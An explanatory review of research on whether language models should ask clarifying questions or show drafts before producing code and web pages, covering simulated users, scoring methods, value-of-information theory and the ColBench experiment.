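# Asking before producing: single-turn and multi-turn work by language models on code and web pages

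## Underspecified requests, questions and simulated users

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a working computer program or a web page from a description in ordinary English. The *artifact* is the finished program, code fix or web page that the person wants. People usually leave details out of their descriptions. A model can fill the gaps itself and deliver the artifact immediately, or it can exchange several messages with the person first. Researchers have run many experiments to find out which works better.

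*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes a small request that shows the difficulty. A user wants a function that tokenizes a text file, which means splitting the text into a list of words and punctuation marks. The user gives the function's name, its one input (the file's location) and the library to use, a Python toolkit for processing language called NLTK. The request does not specify which of NLTK's several tokenizers to use, though one keeps "don't" whole and another splits it into "do" and "n't". It also does not specify whether to lowercase the text, keep punctuation or remove "stopwords", the very common words that many text-analysis programs discard. Nor does it cover what should happen if the file does not exist, or whether the user has NLTK installed. These choices change the output a great deal. Given a file that contains only "To be or not to be", a version that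 lowercases the text and removes stopwords returns an empty list, because every word in the line is on NLTK's stopword list.

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out details on which the correctness of the artifact depends. The tokenizer request also leaves out the names of the variables inside the function, but those don't affect whether the code is correct. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a request as underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) counts a detail as missing if the model could not get the code right without making an assumption it cannot check. A model with access to a project's files can check which version of a library the project uses, but no file records whether this user wants capitals kept. The same paper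 derives six kinds of missing detail from 112 vague bug reports: the exact error, the behaviour the user wants instead, constraints on how to build the fix, outside documents that the report relies on, the steps that reproduce the fault, and the software version or settings. In requests for web pages, the missing details are mostly visual. *Sketch2Code* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2024) starts from a rough hand-drawn sketch, which shows where the boxes go but not the colours or the fonts.

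Underspecified requests are normal. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding assistants. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little else, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) were that bare. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in 11,579 real programming sessions, where developers refined the output message by message instead of describing the whole task at the start. Some may not yet have known what the whole task was.

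### Guessing, asking and showing a draft

A model given the tokenizer request can guess. It picks a tokenizer, decides how to treat capitals and returns the function, with or without mentioning what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research for a user, has separate categories for agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption lets the user object to it without having to discover it first.

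Instead of guessing, the model can ask the user a *clarifying question* to obtain a missing detail, such as whether the function should keep capital letters. Or it can show a provisional version and wait for *draft feedback*, the user's comments on that version. A guess also becomes a draft once the user can reply to it. In the example from Wu and colleagues, one model wrote a function that lowercased the text and removed punctuation and stopwords, and the user then corrected these assumptions. Another model first asked about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation.

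In *single-turn production*, the model gets one message and must return the finished artifact without any further exchange with the user, so it can only guess at what the message leaves out. In *multi-turn collaboration*, the model and the user exchange several messages before the model hands over the final artifact. A "turn" here is an exchange with the user, not a step of work, so a coding agent (a model that can open files and run commands) may take dozens of steps in a single turn. Benchmarks have traditionally tested single-turn production. *FronTalk* (2026), which treats building web pages as a conversation, notes that few earlier web-page benchmarks tested multi-turn collaboration.

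"Multi-turn" therefore covers both questions and drafts. To ask a good question, the model has to identify what information is missing, while the user only has to answer. With a draft, the user has to spot what is wrong, which is easy when a web page has a blue header that should be green but much harder when one line in the middle of a function discards stopwords. A finding that "more turns help" means little without knowing which kind of turn the experiment allowed. *Sketch2Code* (Li and colleagues) tests the two separately, as "question asking" and "feedback following", although even there the model builds a new page after each answer to a question. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a benchmark in which the model asks questions when it writes code and shows drafts when it designs web pages, so the kind of turn changes along with the kind of artifact.

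Questions also take up the user's time, and some answers would change nothing. The *value of information* of a detail is the expected improvement in the result from learning it before acting. A question is worth asking only if that improvement outweighs what it takes to get the answer, such as the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant might ask what the family is eating, or what kind of wood the table is made of. Both answers fill a gap, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the answer about the table is probably worth more.

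### A language model in the user's place

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the person making the request. This *simulated user* is given the hidden details or the target artifact. Researchers score the result against the target, which is called the *reference artifact*.

The procedure starts from a complete task, which for the tokenizer would be a finished function with a full description. The researchers, or a model working for them, cut the description down to a vague request, and the model under test sees only that. A second model sees everything and is instructed to behave as the user. When the model under test asks about capitals, the second model checks the finished function, finds no line that changes them, and replies that capitals should stay. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, call this difference in what the two models can see "information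 asymmetry", and point out that without it the model under test could finish the job without engaging the user.

Studies give the simulated user different instructions, which affect what their results mean. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues have the simulated user answer only from the full bug report and otherwise reply "I don't have that information". M R and colleagues forbid it to volunteer anything the assistant has not asked about. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, add a supervisor, another model that checks each reply for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent sees it. For a document-writing task, Wu and colleagues tell the simulated user to save effort, start out vague and make occasional mistakes, such as a misspelt word or a wrong date. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, have it release at most one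 detail per turn, whether or not the model asks. A model can collect the details under that rule without asking anything, but it has to ask the right questions if the simulated user volunteers nothing.

Researchers simulate users mainly to save money. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with AI assistants, averaging more than 20 minutes each, at a total cost of about $10,000. They put the cost of simulation at less than 3% of that of human evaluation. Training a model is even more demanding, since Wu and colleagues need several different continuations of the same conversation to judge one reply.

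The other reason to use a simulated user is repeatability. Someone who has already answered one model's questions about the tokenizer cannot come to them fresh for the next model, and a new person will want slightly different things. A simulated user can start from the same knowledge every time, even if its wording varies. It may not behave as a person would, and Laban and colleagues present theirs as a tool for studying models rather than users.

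### How researchers score the artifact

Researchers usually evaluate code with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Comparing the program's text with that of a reference solution works badly because many different programs do exactly the same thing, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a program as correct if it passes the tests. The researchers hide the tests from the model because the tests would give away the missing details. For example, the model could tell that this user wants to keep both capitals and stopwords from a test that inputs "To be or not to be" and expects six words back, the first with its capital T.

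The *success rate* is the share of tasks whose artifact passes all its tests. A function that gets nine inputs out of ten right scores the same as one that crashes, so one wrong guess about stopwords can fail the whole task. The tests also reflect what one particular user wants. A tokenizer that lowercases everything is a good program, and it fails here only because this user wanted something else.

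Researchers usually compare web pages as images. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares screenshots of the generated and target pages rather than their code, because very different code can display the same page and a small error in the code can ruin the page. It passes both screenshots through CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Zhou and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction and equals 1 when their directions match.

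CLIP registers the general look of a page and misses details such as the wording. Si and colleagues therefore add four narrower scores. These measure how much of the visible content on either page has a counterpart on the other, how well the text of matching blocks agrees, how close their positions are, and how close their colours are. Li and colleagues, in *Sketch2Code*, average these four with the CLIP score to get what they call visual similarity. They also compute a layout similarity from the areas that each type of component (text, images, buttons and so on) covers on the two pages:

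overlap score = area covered on both pages ÷ area covered on at least one page

If the target has one button and the model draws it at the same size but shifted sideways by half its width, the score for buttons is one third. Layout similarity is the average of these scores over all types, with more weight for types that take up more space.

Image scores give partial credit, so a five-point gain means that pages look somewhat closer to the target on average, whereas a five-point gain in success rate means that five more tasks in every hundred came out entirely right. A screenshot also doesn't show whether a button does anything when someone clicks it.

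### The three conditions

To learn what the extra turns contribute, a study has to run the same model on the same tasks with different access to the details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, in *Ambig-SWE*, set this out most clearly, using 500 bug reports from Python projects. In the condition they call Hidden, the model gets a shortened report and has to produce the fix in one pass. In Interaction it gets the same shortened report but can question a simulated user who holds the full one. In Full it gets the complete report in its first message and again works in one pass. The score in this last condition is the *fully specified baseline*. Li and colleagues, in *SWE-Clar*, apply the same three conditions to 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, and from the three scores they work out how much of the loss the conversation made good:

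share recovered = (Interaction − Hidden) ÷ (Full − Hidden)

Some invented figures show why the baseline is necessary. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks when details are missing and 50% when it can ask about them. If it also solves 50% when given every detail, its questions recovered the whole loss, and the remaining failures are programming failures. If it solves 90% when given every detail, its questions recovered only 30 of the 70 points lost. Without this baseline, a study can show that asking helped by 30 points, but not how much of the loss it recovered.

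Some authors instead divide the Interaction score by the Full score, which gives a higher number. A model that scores 60 in the Hidden condition, 64 in Interaction and 80 in Full reaches 80% of its Full score with questions, even though the questions recovered only a fifth of the loss. The Hidden condition is just as necessary. Laban and colleagues compare conversations in which the details arrive gradually with a single message that contains all of them, but they do not run a single pass with the details missing. They can therefore measure how far a conversation falls short of a complete request, but not whether it beats guessing.

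In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user also knows which files need changing and will say so if the model asks, so a conversation can yield information that the full report does not contain. The Full condition is therefore not quite an upper limit on performance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required models to interact when they compared the three conditions, so the Interaction score measures how well a model uses questions once told to ask, not whether it would ask unprompted. They had a model write the shortened reports, which tend to keep fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague reports do. They accepted this difference because a naturally vague report has no verified complete version, which the Full condition requires.

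## What theory says a question is worth

Suppose the tokenizer request leaves open only whether to keep capital letters, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the user wants them kept. If it guesses, it should keep them, and it will be right 60% of the time. Asking raises that to 100%, provided the user answers correctly and the model writes the function without mistakes. The question is worth asking if this gain of 40 percentage points outweighs the trouble to the user.

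Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a general rule for assistants built on language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. Every artifact it could deliver has a utility, a number for how well that artifact serves a user with a particular want. If the model has to act immediately, it should pick the artifact with the highest expected utility, which is the average over the possible wants, weighted by their probabilities:

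value of acting now = highest expected utility of any artifact

When only the exactly right artifact counts, this is just the probability of the best guess. To judge a question, the model goes through the answers the user might give, works out its new probabilities after each one, and finds the best artifact under those:

value after asking = sum over all answers of (probability of the answer × value of acting on it)

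value of information = value after asking − value of acting now

The model then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. Once no question is worth that burden, it stops asking and delivers the artifact.

Dong and colleagues take the idea from decision theory, citing a 1961 textbook by Raiffa and Schlaifer and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". The theorem behind it is that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, but Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The intuition is that someone who has the answer can still do whatever they would have done without it. A question has no value if every possible answer leads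 to the same artifact.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this to clarifying questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each question by averaging the usefulness of its likely answers, weighted by probability. They did not subtract the value of acting now. This value is the same for every question, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but without it the score cannot show whether to ask at all. They trained a neural network to judge usefulness on about 77,000 posts, treating the question actually asked on a post as useful and questions from similar posts as useless. A high score therefore means that a question resembles what people ask. They did not measure whether the answers led to better solutions.

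### Information gain

A different tradition measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whatever the uncertainty is about. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley proposed using this measure to choose scientific experiments in 1956, and Bernardo justified it using decision theory only in 1979. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, usually measured in bits. It is zero when one possibility is certain, one bit when two possibilities are equally likely, and 0.97 bits for the 60–40 guess about capitals.

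expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

This quantity doesn't depend on how the answer will be used. If the model has ten equally likely names for a variable inside the tokenizer, asking the user to choose one gains 3.3 bits, over three times as much as asking about capitals. But the value of that information is zero, because the function works the same under any name.

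Information gain is still useful when a model cannot easily list everything a user might want. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) treat all the solutions that fit the request as equally likely. They show that the best question, for a given number of possible answers, is then the one that splits the solutions most evenly. For example, the tokenizer could have eight versions, one for each combination of choices about capitals, punctuation and stopwords. Asking about capitals leaves four versions whatever the user replies, a gain of one bit. Asking whether the user wants the one version that discards all three gains only 0.54 bits, because the answer is probably no, which leaves seven versions.

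Yet if the model must deliver right after this one question, the two options are equally good, because either raises its chance of success from one in eight to one in four. The even split is better when the model can ask more questions. Two more even splits identify the right version for certain, whereas checking one version at a time can take seven questions in total.

To apply this to code, Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model write a sample of candidate programs and five questions, each of which is a test case. In an "open" question, the model gives an input and asks what the program should return. In a "binary" question, it also proposes the output and asks whether it is right. The method runs every program on every input, counts how the results divide the programs, and picks the question with the largest gain to ask. It can't ask about variable names, because test cases only concern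 what a program does.

They tried this on 47 competition-level problems, using the hidden correct program to answer the questions. Before any question, 36% of the programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote passed the hidden tests. After one open question chosen for its information gain, 68% did, compared with 59% after a question the model simply thought up. After four questions, the figures were 87% and 75%. On an easier set of problems, the two methods ended almost level, at about 84%. Part of the improvement is unrelated to learning what the user wants, because the method also removes ordinary bugs by discarding candidate programs that fail the test cases it has collected.

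### Three missing details

The value of one answer depends on what else is missing. Suppose now that the user has firm views on capitals, punctuation and stopwords, and that learning one of these views says nothing about the others. The model guesses each correctly 60% of the time. When it has a complete description, it writes a function that passes all the tests 80% of the time. If it asks nothing, it needs three lucky guesses and a correct implementation:

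0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.17

Each answer replaces one of the 0.6s with a 1. Success rises from 17% to 29% with one answer, 48% with two and 80% with three. The first answer adds 12 points, the second 19 and the third 32. Early answers add less because the function usually still fails on one of the details the model has to guess.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information complements if each is worth more to someone who already has the others, and substitutes if each is worth less. In their example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, temperature and dew point are complements, since rain is likely when the two are close and neither reveals much alone. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes.

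A model that evaluates one question at a time can choose badly when questions are complements, meaning their answers are worth more together than separately. If each question carries a 15-point penalty, the first one adds only 12 points, so the model delivers without asking and succeeds 17% of the time. Asking all three would carry a 45-point penalty and leave a net 35, about twice as much. The rule in Dong and colleagues considers only one question ahead, so it would lead to this mistake. A model can avoid it by valuing the three questions together and asking them in a single message, which may also bother the user less than three separate interruptions.

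It is also better to concentrate questions when they are complements. If a user wants two such functions but has the patience to answer only three questions, all three should be about the same function. That yields 0.97 working functions on average, against 0.77 if the questions are split two and one. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found a similar result for picking the best of several alternatives by measuring them. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to spread the measurements evenly.

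The rising pattern depends on the assumptions, however. The table gives the expected score, in per cent, when one assumption changes at a time.

| Answers received | Original example | Partial credit | Unequal details | Details that go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 48 | 17 | 48 |
| 1 | 29 | 59 | 43 | 80 |
| 2 | 48 | 69 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With partial credit, a working function gets a third of the marks for each correct detail, and every answer adds the same 11 points. Image scores for web pages also give partial credit, so there is less reason to expect the last answer to add the most points there.

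In the "unequal" column, the model's guesses about the three details are right 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, and it asks about the least certain detail first. The starting point is the same as in the original example, but the last answer adds only 8 points. In the last column, the details are perfectly correlated. A user building a search index wants to discard capitals, punctuation and stopwords, while a user who will display the text wants to keep them all, so one answer settles all three details and the other two questions add nothing.

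The test cases in Kobalczyk and colleagues' paper behave more like substitutes. On the competition problems, the first open question chosen for information gain added 32 points, and the next three added 15, 3 and 1.5. The gains probably shrink because one test case can settle several details, as the "To be or not to be" test does for capitals and stopwords. The method also asks its most informative question first, which would make later gains smaller.

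### When a question does not pay

Asking a question gains little when the model's default guess is almost certainly right. If the guess is right 97% of the time and the implementation works 80% of the time, the answer raises the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, and by less if other details are still missing.

A question is also worth less if the user may be unable to answer it. If the user knows the third detail in the example only half the time, asking about it is worth 16 points instead of 32. Rao and Daumé illustrate this with someone who needs help configuring the operating system Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer matters. Asking for the make of their wifi card is pointless because the answer is unlikely to be useful. Asking whether they run an exact version on an exact type of processor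 is too specific, since "no" or "I do not know" would help very little. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave "I don't know" out of their calculation and treat it as random noise, so their method can rate a question highly even if few users could answer it.

When a detail is in the project's files, a question about it is worth only as much as the answer adds to what the model could find out for itself. For a library version recorded there, that is nothing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that an agent that asks too early may ask about something it would soon have seen. Asking too late is also a problem, because the answer cannot fix work that already rests on a wrong assumption.

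Finally, a mistake may be cheap to fix. If the user will notice a wrong guess and have it corrected, the model should ask only when

cost of the question < chance that the guess is wrong × cost of noticing and fixing the error

If a guess is right 60% of the time, a question that takes the user 30 seconds saves time on average only if repairing a wrong guess would take more than 75 seconds. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the repair would have to take more than five minutes. Changing the colour of a header rarely takes that long. Repairing the damage from a tokenizer that silently drops stopwords from a year of stored data could take longer, because the user may not notice the problem for months.

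Dong and colleagues tested how well a model can weigh such costs. In one experiment the model played a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. They compared a value-of-information rule with a model that keeps asking until its stated confidence reaches a threshold, whatever is at stake. In the paper's example, the threshold model took 17 questions to identify an alpaca, and the rule took 8. With a patient, the threshold model stopped after 9 questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the rule asked 13 and got it right. On average, the rule asked far fewer questions about animals than a 90% threshold did with Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.2 against 11.3), but more with GPT-4.1 (11.5 against 8.5).

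Their shopping experiment is closer to an underspecified request for an artifact. They removed details such as size and colour from instructions to buy a product, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the purchase matched the intended one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 without asking anything and 0.63 after about three questions, so each question added roughly 0.03. Asking was worthwhile with a penalty of 0.01 per question, but with a penalty of 0.05 the rule still asked 1.7 questions on average and ended at 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for never asking.

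### A draft as a question

The same arithmetic applies to drafts, because showing a draft amounts to asking "Is this what you want?" When there are many possibilities, a bare yes or no gives little information on average. With eight equally likely tokenizers, it gains only 0.54 bits, the same as the lopsided question above. But people rarely say only "no". If the user replies that the capitals should stay and the rest is fine, the reply settles all three details and gains the full three bits.

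A draft can also reveal missing details that the model had not identified. A user who sees empty output for "To be or not to be" will object, even if the model did not account for stopwords.

The binary test cases in Kobalczyk and colleagues are small drafts of this kind, since the user accepts or rejects a proposed output for a given input. Open questions, in which the user supplies the output, usually did better. For GPT-4o-mini on the competition problems, four questions chosen for information gain brought the success rate to 87% when they were open and 75% when they were binary. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that open questions probably demand more thought from a person. A program computed the answers in their experiment, so the results don't account for that extra effort.

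Whether to show a draft or ask a question therefore depends on how much effort each takes and how much it reveals. Since errors in a program are harder to spot than errors on a web page, the user's silence about a line of code is weak evidence that the line is right. The first draft may also already be correct, in which case the user only has to accept it.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

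All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 60% probability turn out true about 60% of the time. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated about animals and less so about diagnoses. An overconfident model asks too little, while one that overestimates how much the answers will help asks too often. With accurate probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking should do no worse on average than never asking. But at the highest penalty in Dong and colleagues' guessing game, the rule scored −0.96 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while never asking scored 0. The model may have expected too much from the answers.

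Kobalczyk and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide to what someone else has in mind. They also had models play an animal guessing game, scored from 0 to 10 by how high the model ranked the right animal after ten questions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 when all candidate animals were treated as equally likely, 4.9 when it generated questions directly, and 4.1 when the candidates were weighted by the model's own probabilities. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3-70B. The order was different for GPT-4o-mini, but equal weights were still best. These models are old, and newer ones may give better probabilities.

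Calibration doesn't help with a possibility that the model never generates. Suppose the model habitually converts text to lowercase, so every candidate program in the sample does this. A question about capitals wouldn't distinguish between the candidates, so its estimated value would be zero. The model would be certain about using lowercase even if the user wanted to keep the capitals.

The theory also assumes that the model uses the answers well. Skyrms points out that Good's proof requires a decision-maker who updates correctly on what they learn and then chooses the best act. A model may instead ask whether to remove stopwords, be told to keep them, and remove them anyway. If the model in the three-detail example overlooks each answer a quarter of the time and falls back on its guess, three answers raise its success rate to 58% instead of 80%.

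Good's proof also requires that gathering the information does not change the situation. Skyrms gives a counterexample from a comedy film, in which a man checks that a match is dry by lighting it. For a language model, the equivalent assumption is that it programs as well at the end of a conversation as from a single complete message. If the conversation lowered its rate of correct implementation from 80% to 60%, even three perfect answers could not raise success above 60%.

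## The ColBench experiment: one pass against up to ten rounds

The arithmetic gives a reason to expect questions to help, but it doesn't show whether ordinary models ask useful questions and use the answers well. In March 2025, Zhou and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published a direct test. They built their benchmark, ColBench, mainly to train models to collaborate, but they also ran four existing models on it without that training. Each model worked on the tasks both in a single turn and over up to ten rounds with a simulated user.

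### Questions for code, drafts for web pages

In half of ColBench, called Backend Programming, the user wants a Python function of up to 50 lines. The model receives a short description and the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. In one example, the user wants a function that summarizes the events and interactions in the life of someone called Renesmee. The model asks what form the interaction log takes, and the user replies that it is a list of dictionaries, which are sets of values stored under named keys.

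The simulated user can see the reference function. It answers each question briefly in ordinary English and may not write code. When the model is ready to answer, it writes "I WANT TO ANSWER" followed by its function, which must pass ten hidden tests. The test set has 1,000 of these tasks.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote these functions and their descriptions and tests, using excerpts of web text for ideas. None of the functions was written to meet a real need. Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if the function passed its own tests, and they inspected the test set by hand. When they test other models, the same Llama model plays the user. They warn in the instructions for their code that using a smaller model in that role may give different results.

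In the other half, Frontend Design, the model has to write a web page of around 100 lines of HTML, the language that describes a page's content and structure. The 500 test pages come from WebSight, an existing collection. The model starts with a general description that leaves out details such as the layout and the colours. In each round it can write a complete page, which a browser turns into an image. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that can read images, plays the user by comparing the draft with the reference page and describing the differences. The final score is the CLIP similarity between the model's final page and the reference page.

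The conversation prompts in the paper's appendix show that only the backend task uses clarifying questions. The backend prompt urges the model to ask them. The frontend prompt tells the model to expect "a few rounds of revisions" and warns that the user sees only the rendered image and cannot respond to text questions.

One of the published conversations illustrates this rule. A user wants a site for a creative agency with a diagonal grid pattern and bold colours. The model, a Llama that Zhou and colleagues had already trained on ColBench, asks about the agency's name, its logo, the main button, the colours and the pages to include, then supplies a draft anyway. The simulated user answers none of the questions. It replies that the draft aligns its text to the left while the target page centres it, and that the draft has a white background with a blue header. Any gain on web pages therefore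 comes from feedback on drafts, whereas the gain on code comes from questions and answers.

### Results for models without extra training

The table gives the success rate on the backend tasks, in per cent. "8B" and "70B" mark the Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Single-turn production | Up to ten rounds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
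| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| o1-mini | 13.1 | 30.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 40.4 | 24.2 |

Every model more than doubled its success rate. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of each gain is at most about two percentage points, so the gains are too large to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks. The smallest model also did better with questions than GPT-4o did without them, although GPT-4o is a much better programmer.

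GPT-4o gained the most points and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an answer raises a model's score more if the model can turn it into working code. A stronger model may also ask better questions, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the target functions and simulated the user, and it was also one of the models tested. This may have helped it guess the target functions. If so, the advantage was small, because it solved slightly fewer tasks than GPT-4o in one pass.

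The models also made better web pages when they could show drafts. Zhou and colleagues report the average CLIP similarity and a win rate, which is the share of tasks on which a model's page beats the one that GPT-4o made over several rounds. GPT-4o with several rounds therefore scores 50% by definition, and a page made in one pass always competes against a page that benefited from feedback. If Llama 3.1 8B loses most of these contests in one pass, part of the reason is that it is weaker at web design than GPT-4o. Measuring what the drafts contributed requires comparing a model's win rate in one pass with its own win rate over several rounds. The win rate also ignores margins, so a page that is barely closer to the target counts as much as one that is far closer.

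All four of these models date from 2024. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran some newer models on the backend tasks, again with a limit of ten rounds. They report the success rate and the share of individual tests passed, which gives partial credit. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of tests a model passed on the tasks it failed. All figures are percentages.

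| Model | Tests passed | Success rate | Tests passed on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.9 | 40.3 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5 | 38.2 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.3 | 34.2 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2 | 15.3 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 14.0 | 12 |

Functions that failed usually failed badly, passing about two tests out of ten on average. If the typical failure were one overlooked special case, they would have passed eight or nine. A mistake about something basic, such as the form of the input, would produce scores this low because it can make a function crash on every test.

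Kong and colleagues did not test single-turn production, so their results do not show whether newer models gain as much from asking. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, so their results are not exactly comparable with the 2025 figures. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash, which came out more than a year after GPT-4o, did no better than GPT-4o had. If programming errors were the main obstacle, the newer model should have done better. The obstacle may instead be details that the models never learn, or faults in the simulated user and the tests.

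### One request, three conversations

Zhou and colleagues print three conversations about the same backend task. The user wants a function called recognize_tribe, which takes ancestral_data and demographic_stats as inputs and decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. In the request, the user does not specify the inputs' format or the conditions a tribe must meet.

Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, asked what information the inputs contain and whether there is a threshold. The user said that the tribe needs a certain ancestry ratio and certain documents. The model then asked how the ratio works and whether the list of documents is fixed. The user replied that at least 25% of the population must have the required ancestry, and named three documents: ancestral certificates, identity proofs and tribal affiliations. After these two rounds, the model wrote a function that failed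 the tests.

GPT-4o asked questions for three rounds. The user said it did not know the exact percentage, then gave it as 0.25 in the next reply. It also said that the data might record existing recognition under a key called "recognised_tribe". Two of the user's replies break off mid-word, probably because of a length limit. GPT-4o's function also failed.

Both functions probably failed because neither model had asked whether demographic_stats is a list or a dictionary. Both treat it as a single dictionary, but in the remaining conversation the user describes it as a list of dictionaries. Python stops with an error if a program looks up a named key directly in a list, so Llama's function would crash on every tribe, and GPT-4o's on every tribe that did not already have recognition.

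The remaining conversation is with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Zhou and colleagues had trained on ColBench. In its first message, it asked whether the inputs were "lists, dictionaries, or something else". It kept asking questions for three more rounds, but the user never disclosed the 0.25 threshold. The user kept replying that it was unsure of the proportion, even though it could see the reference function and had given the figure in both other conversations. The model wrote a version with 0.5 as a placeholder, noticed that the placeholder had no effect, and dropped the ratio. Its final function passed all ten tests by approving a tribe if it already has recognition or if the three documents are present.

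The function passed even though it omits one of the target's conditions, so the tests cannot have checked that condition properly, and they may have checked very little. The function looks for the three documents among each dictionary's keys, but the user had said those keys were "ancestry" and "documents". It looks for existing recognition under "recognized", but the user had told GPT-4o that the key was "recognised_tribe". If the user described the data correctly, the function rejects every tribe and could pass only if rejection was the correct result in all ten tests. A success on ColBench is therefore weak evidence that the model understood what the user wanted. The weakness of the tests does not by itself explain the gain from extra rounds, because functions written in one pass are run on the same tests.

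From conversations like these, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models without extra training ask some important questions but "quickly jump into conclusions" before they have enough information. Both models that failed here did stop with most of their ten rounds unused, although the prompt urged them to ask questions. Zhou and colleagues also write that the trained model answers only once it has all the information, but in this transcript it answered without the threshold. Its question about the form of the data probably mattered more. Using all ten rounds doesn't guarantee success, and a model can succeed after two if it has asked about the right thing.

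### More text and more attempts

During a conversation, the model gets the user's answers, but it also writes more before it commits to a final version. Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning first, so perhaps the extra text would have helped even if nobody had replied.

The results for o1-mini count against this. OpenAI trained that model to reason at length before it answers, so it had the benefit of extra text even in a single turn. It still solved only 13.1% of the tasks in one pass, fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, and it gained 17.2 percentage points when it could talk to the user. A model can't learn through reasoning alone that the user's data has a key with the British spelling "recognised_tribe".

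Kong and colleagues provide further evidence from two prompting methods that make a model write more. ReAct has the model write down its reasoning before each step. With Qwen3-4B, it barely changed the success rate, which was 15.3% without it and 14.5% with it. Reflexion, which has the model review its earlier attempts in words, raised the rate to 18.4%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar: 14.0% with neither method, 13.5% with ReAct and 16.8% with Reflexion. These are small models, and they could talk to the user in every case, so the figures measure only what extra text adds to a conversation. It added about three points at most, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the conversation as a whole added 15 to 24.

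The cleanest way to test whether the user's replies cause the gain is to withhold them and keep everything else the same. ColBench has no such condition, but *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work through dialogue, does. The agent receives the user's opening request, but every question it asks after that gets the reply "the user is not available." It can still write as much as it likes and work through as many steps. On a sample of 50 problems, performance fell significantly for every model tested, which suggests that the content of the replies causes the gain. However, the loss may be larger than it would be for an agent that expected to work alone, because this agent uses a method designed for dialogue and may waste effort on questions that nobody answers.

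*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) holds the amount of text constant instead. It has pairs of models play cooperative games in which each player has private information, and it divides a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over different numbers of turns. It compares these conversations with a version in which one model summarizes what it knows and the other acts immediately. The conversations often did no better than the summary, so splitting the same amount of text into more turns does not reliably help. This is compatible with the ColBench results. The models in ColBench's single-turn condition never received a summary of what the user knew, and talking to the user can work better than guessing even if it works no better than a good description.

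Extra attempts are a bigger concern for the web pages than for the code. A model writing a function gets one scored attempt and never sees the results of the hidden tests, but a model designing a page can produce up to ten drafts, and some of the improvement might come from revision alone. Testing this would require letting the model revise its page the same number of times without comments. Zhou and colleagues did not do this, so their frontend results show the combined effect of revision and feedback.

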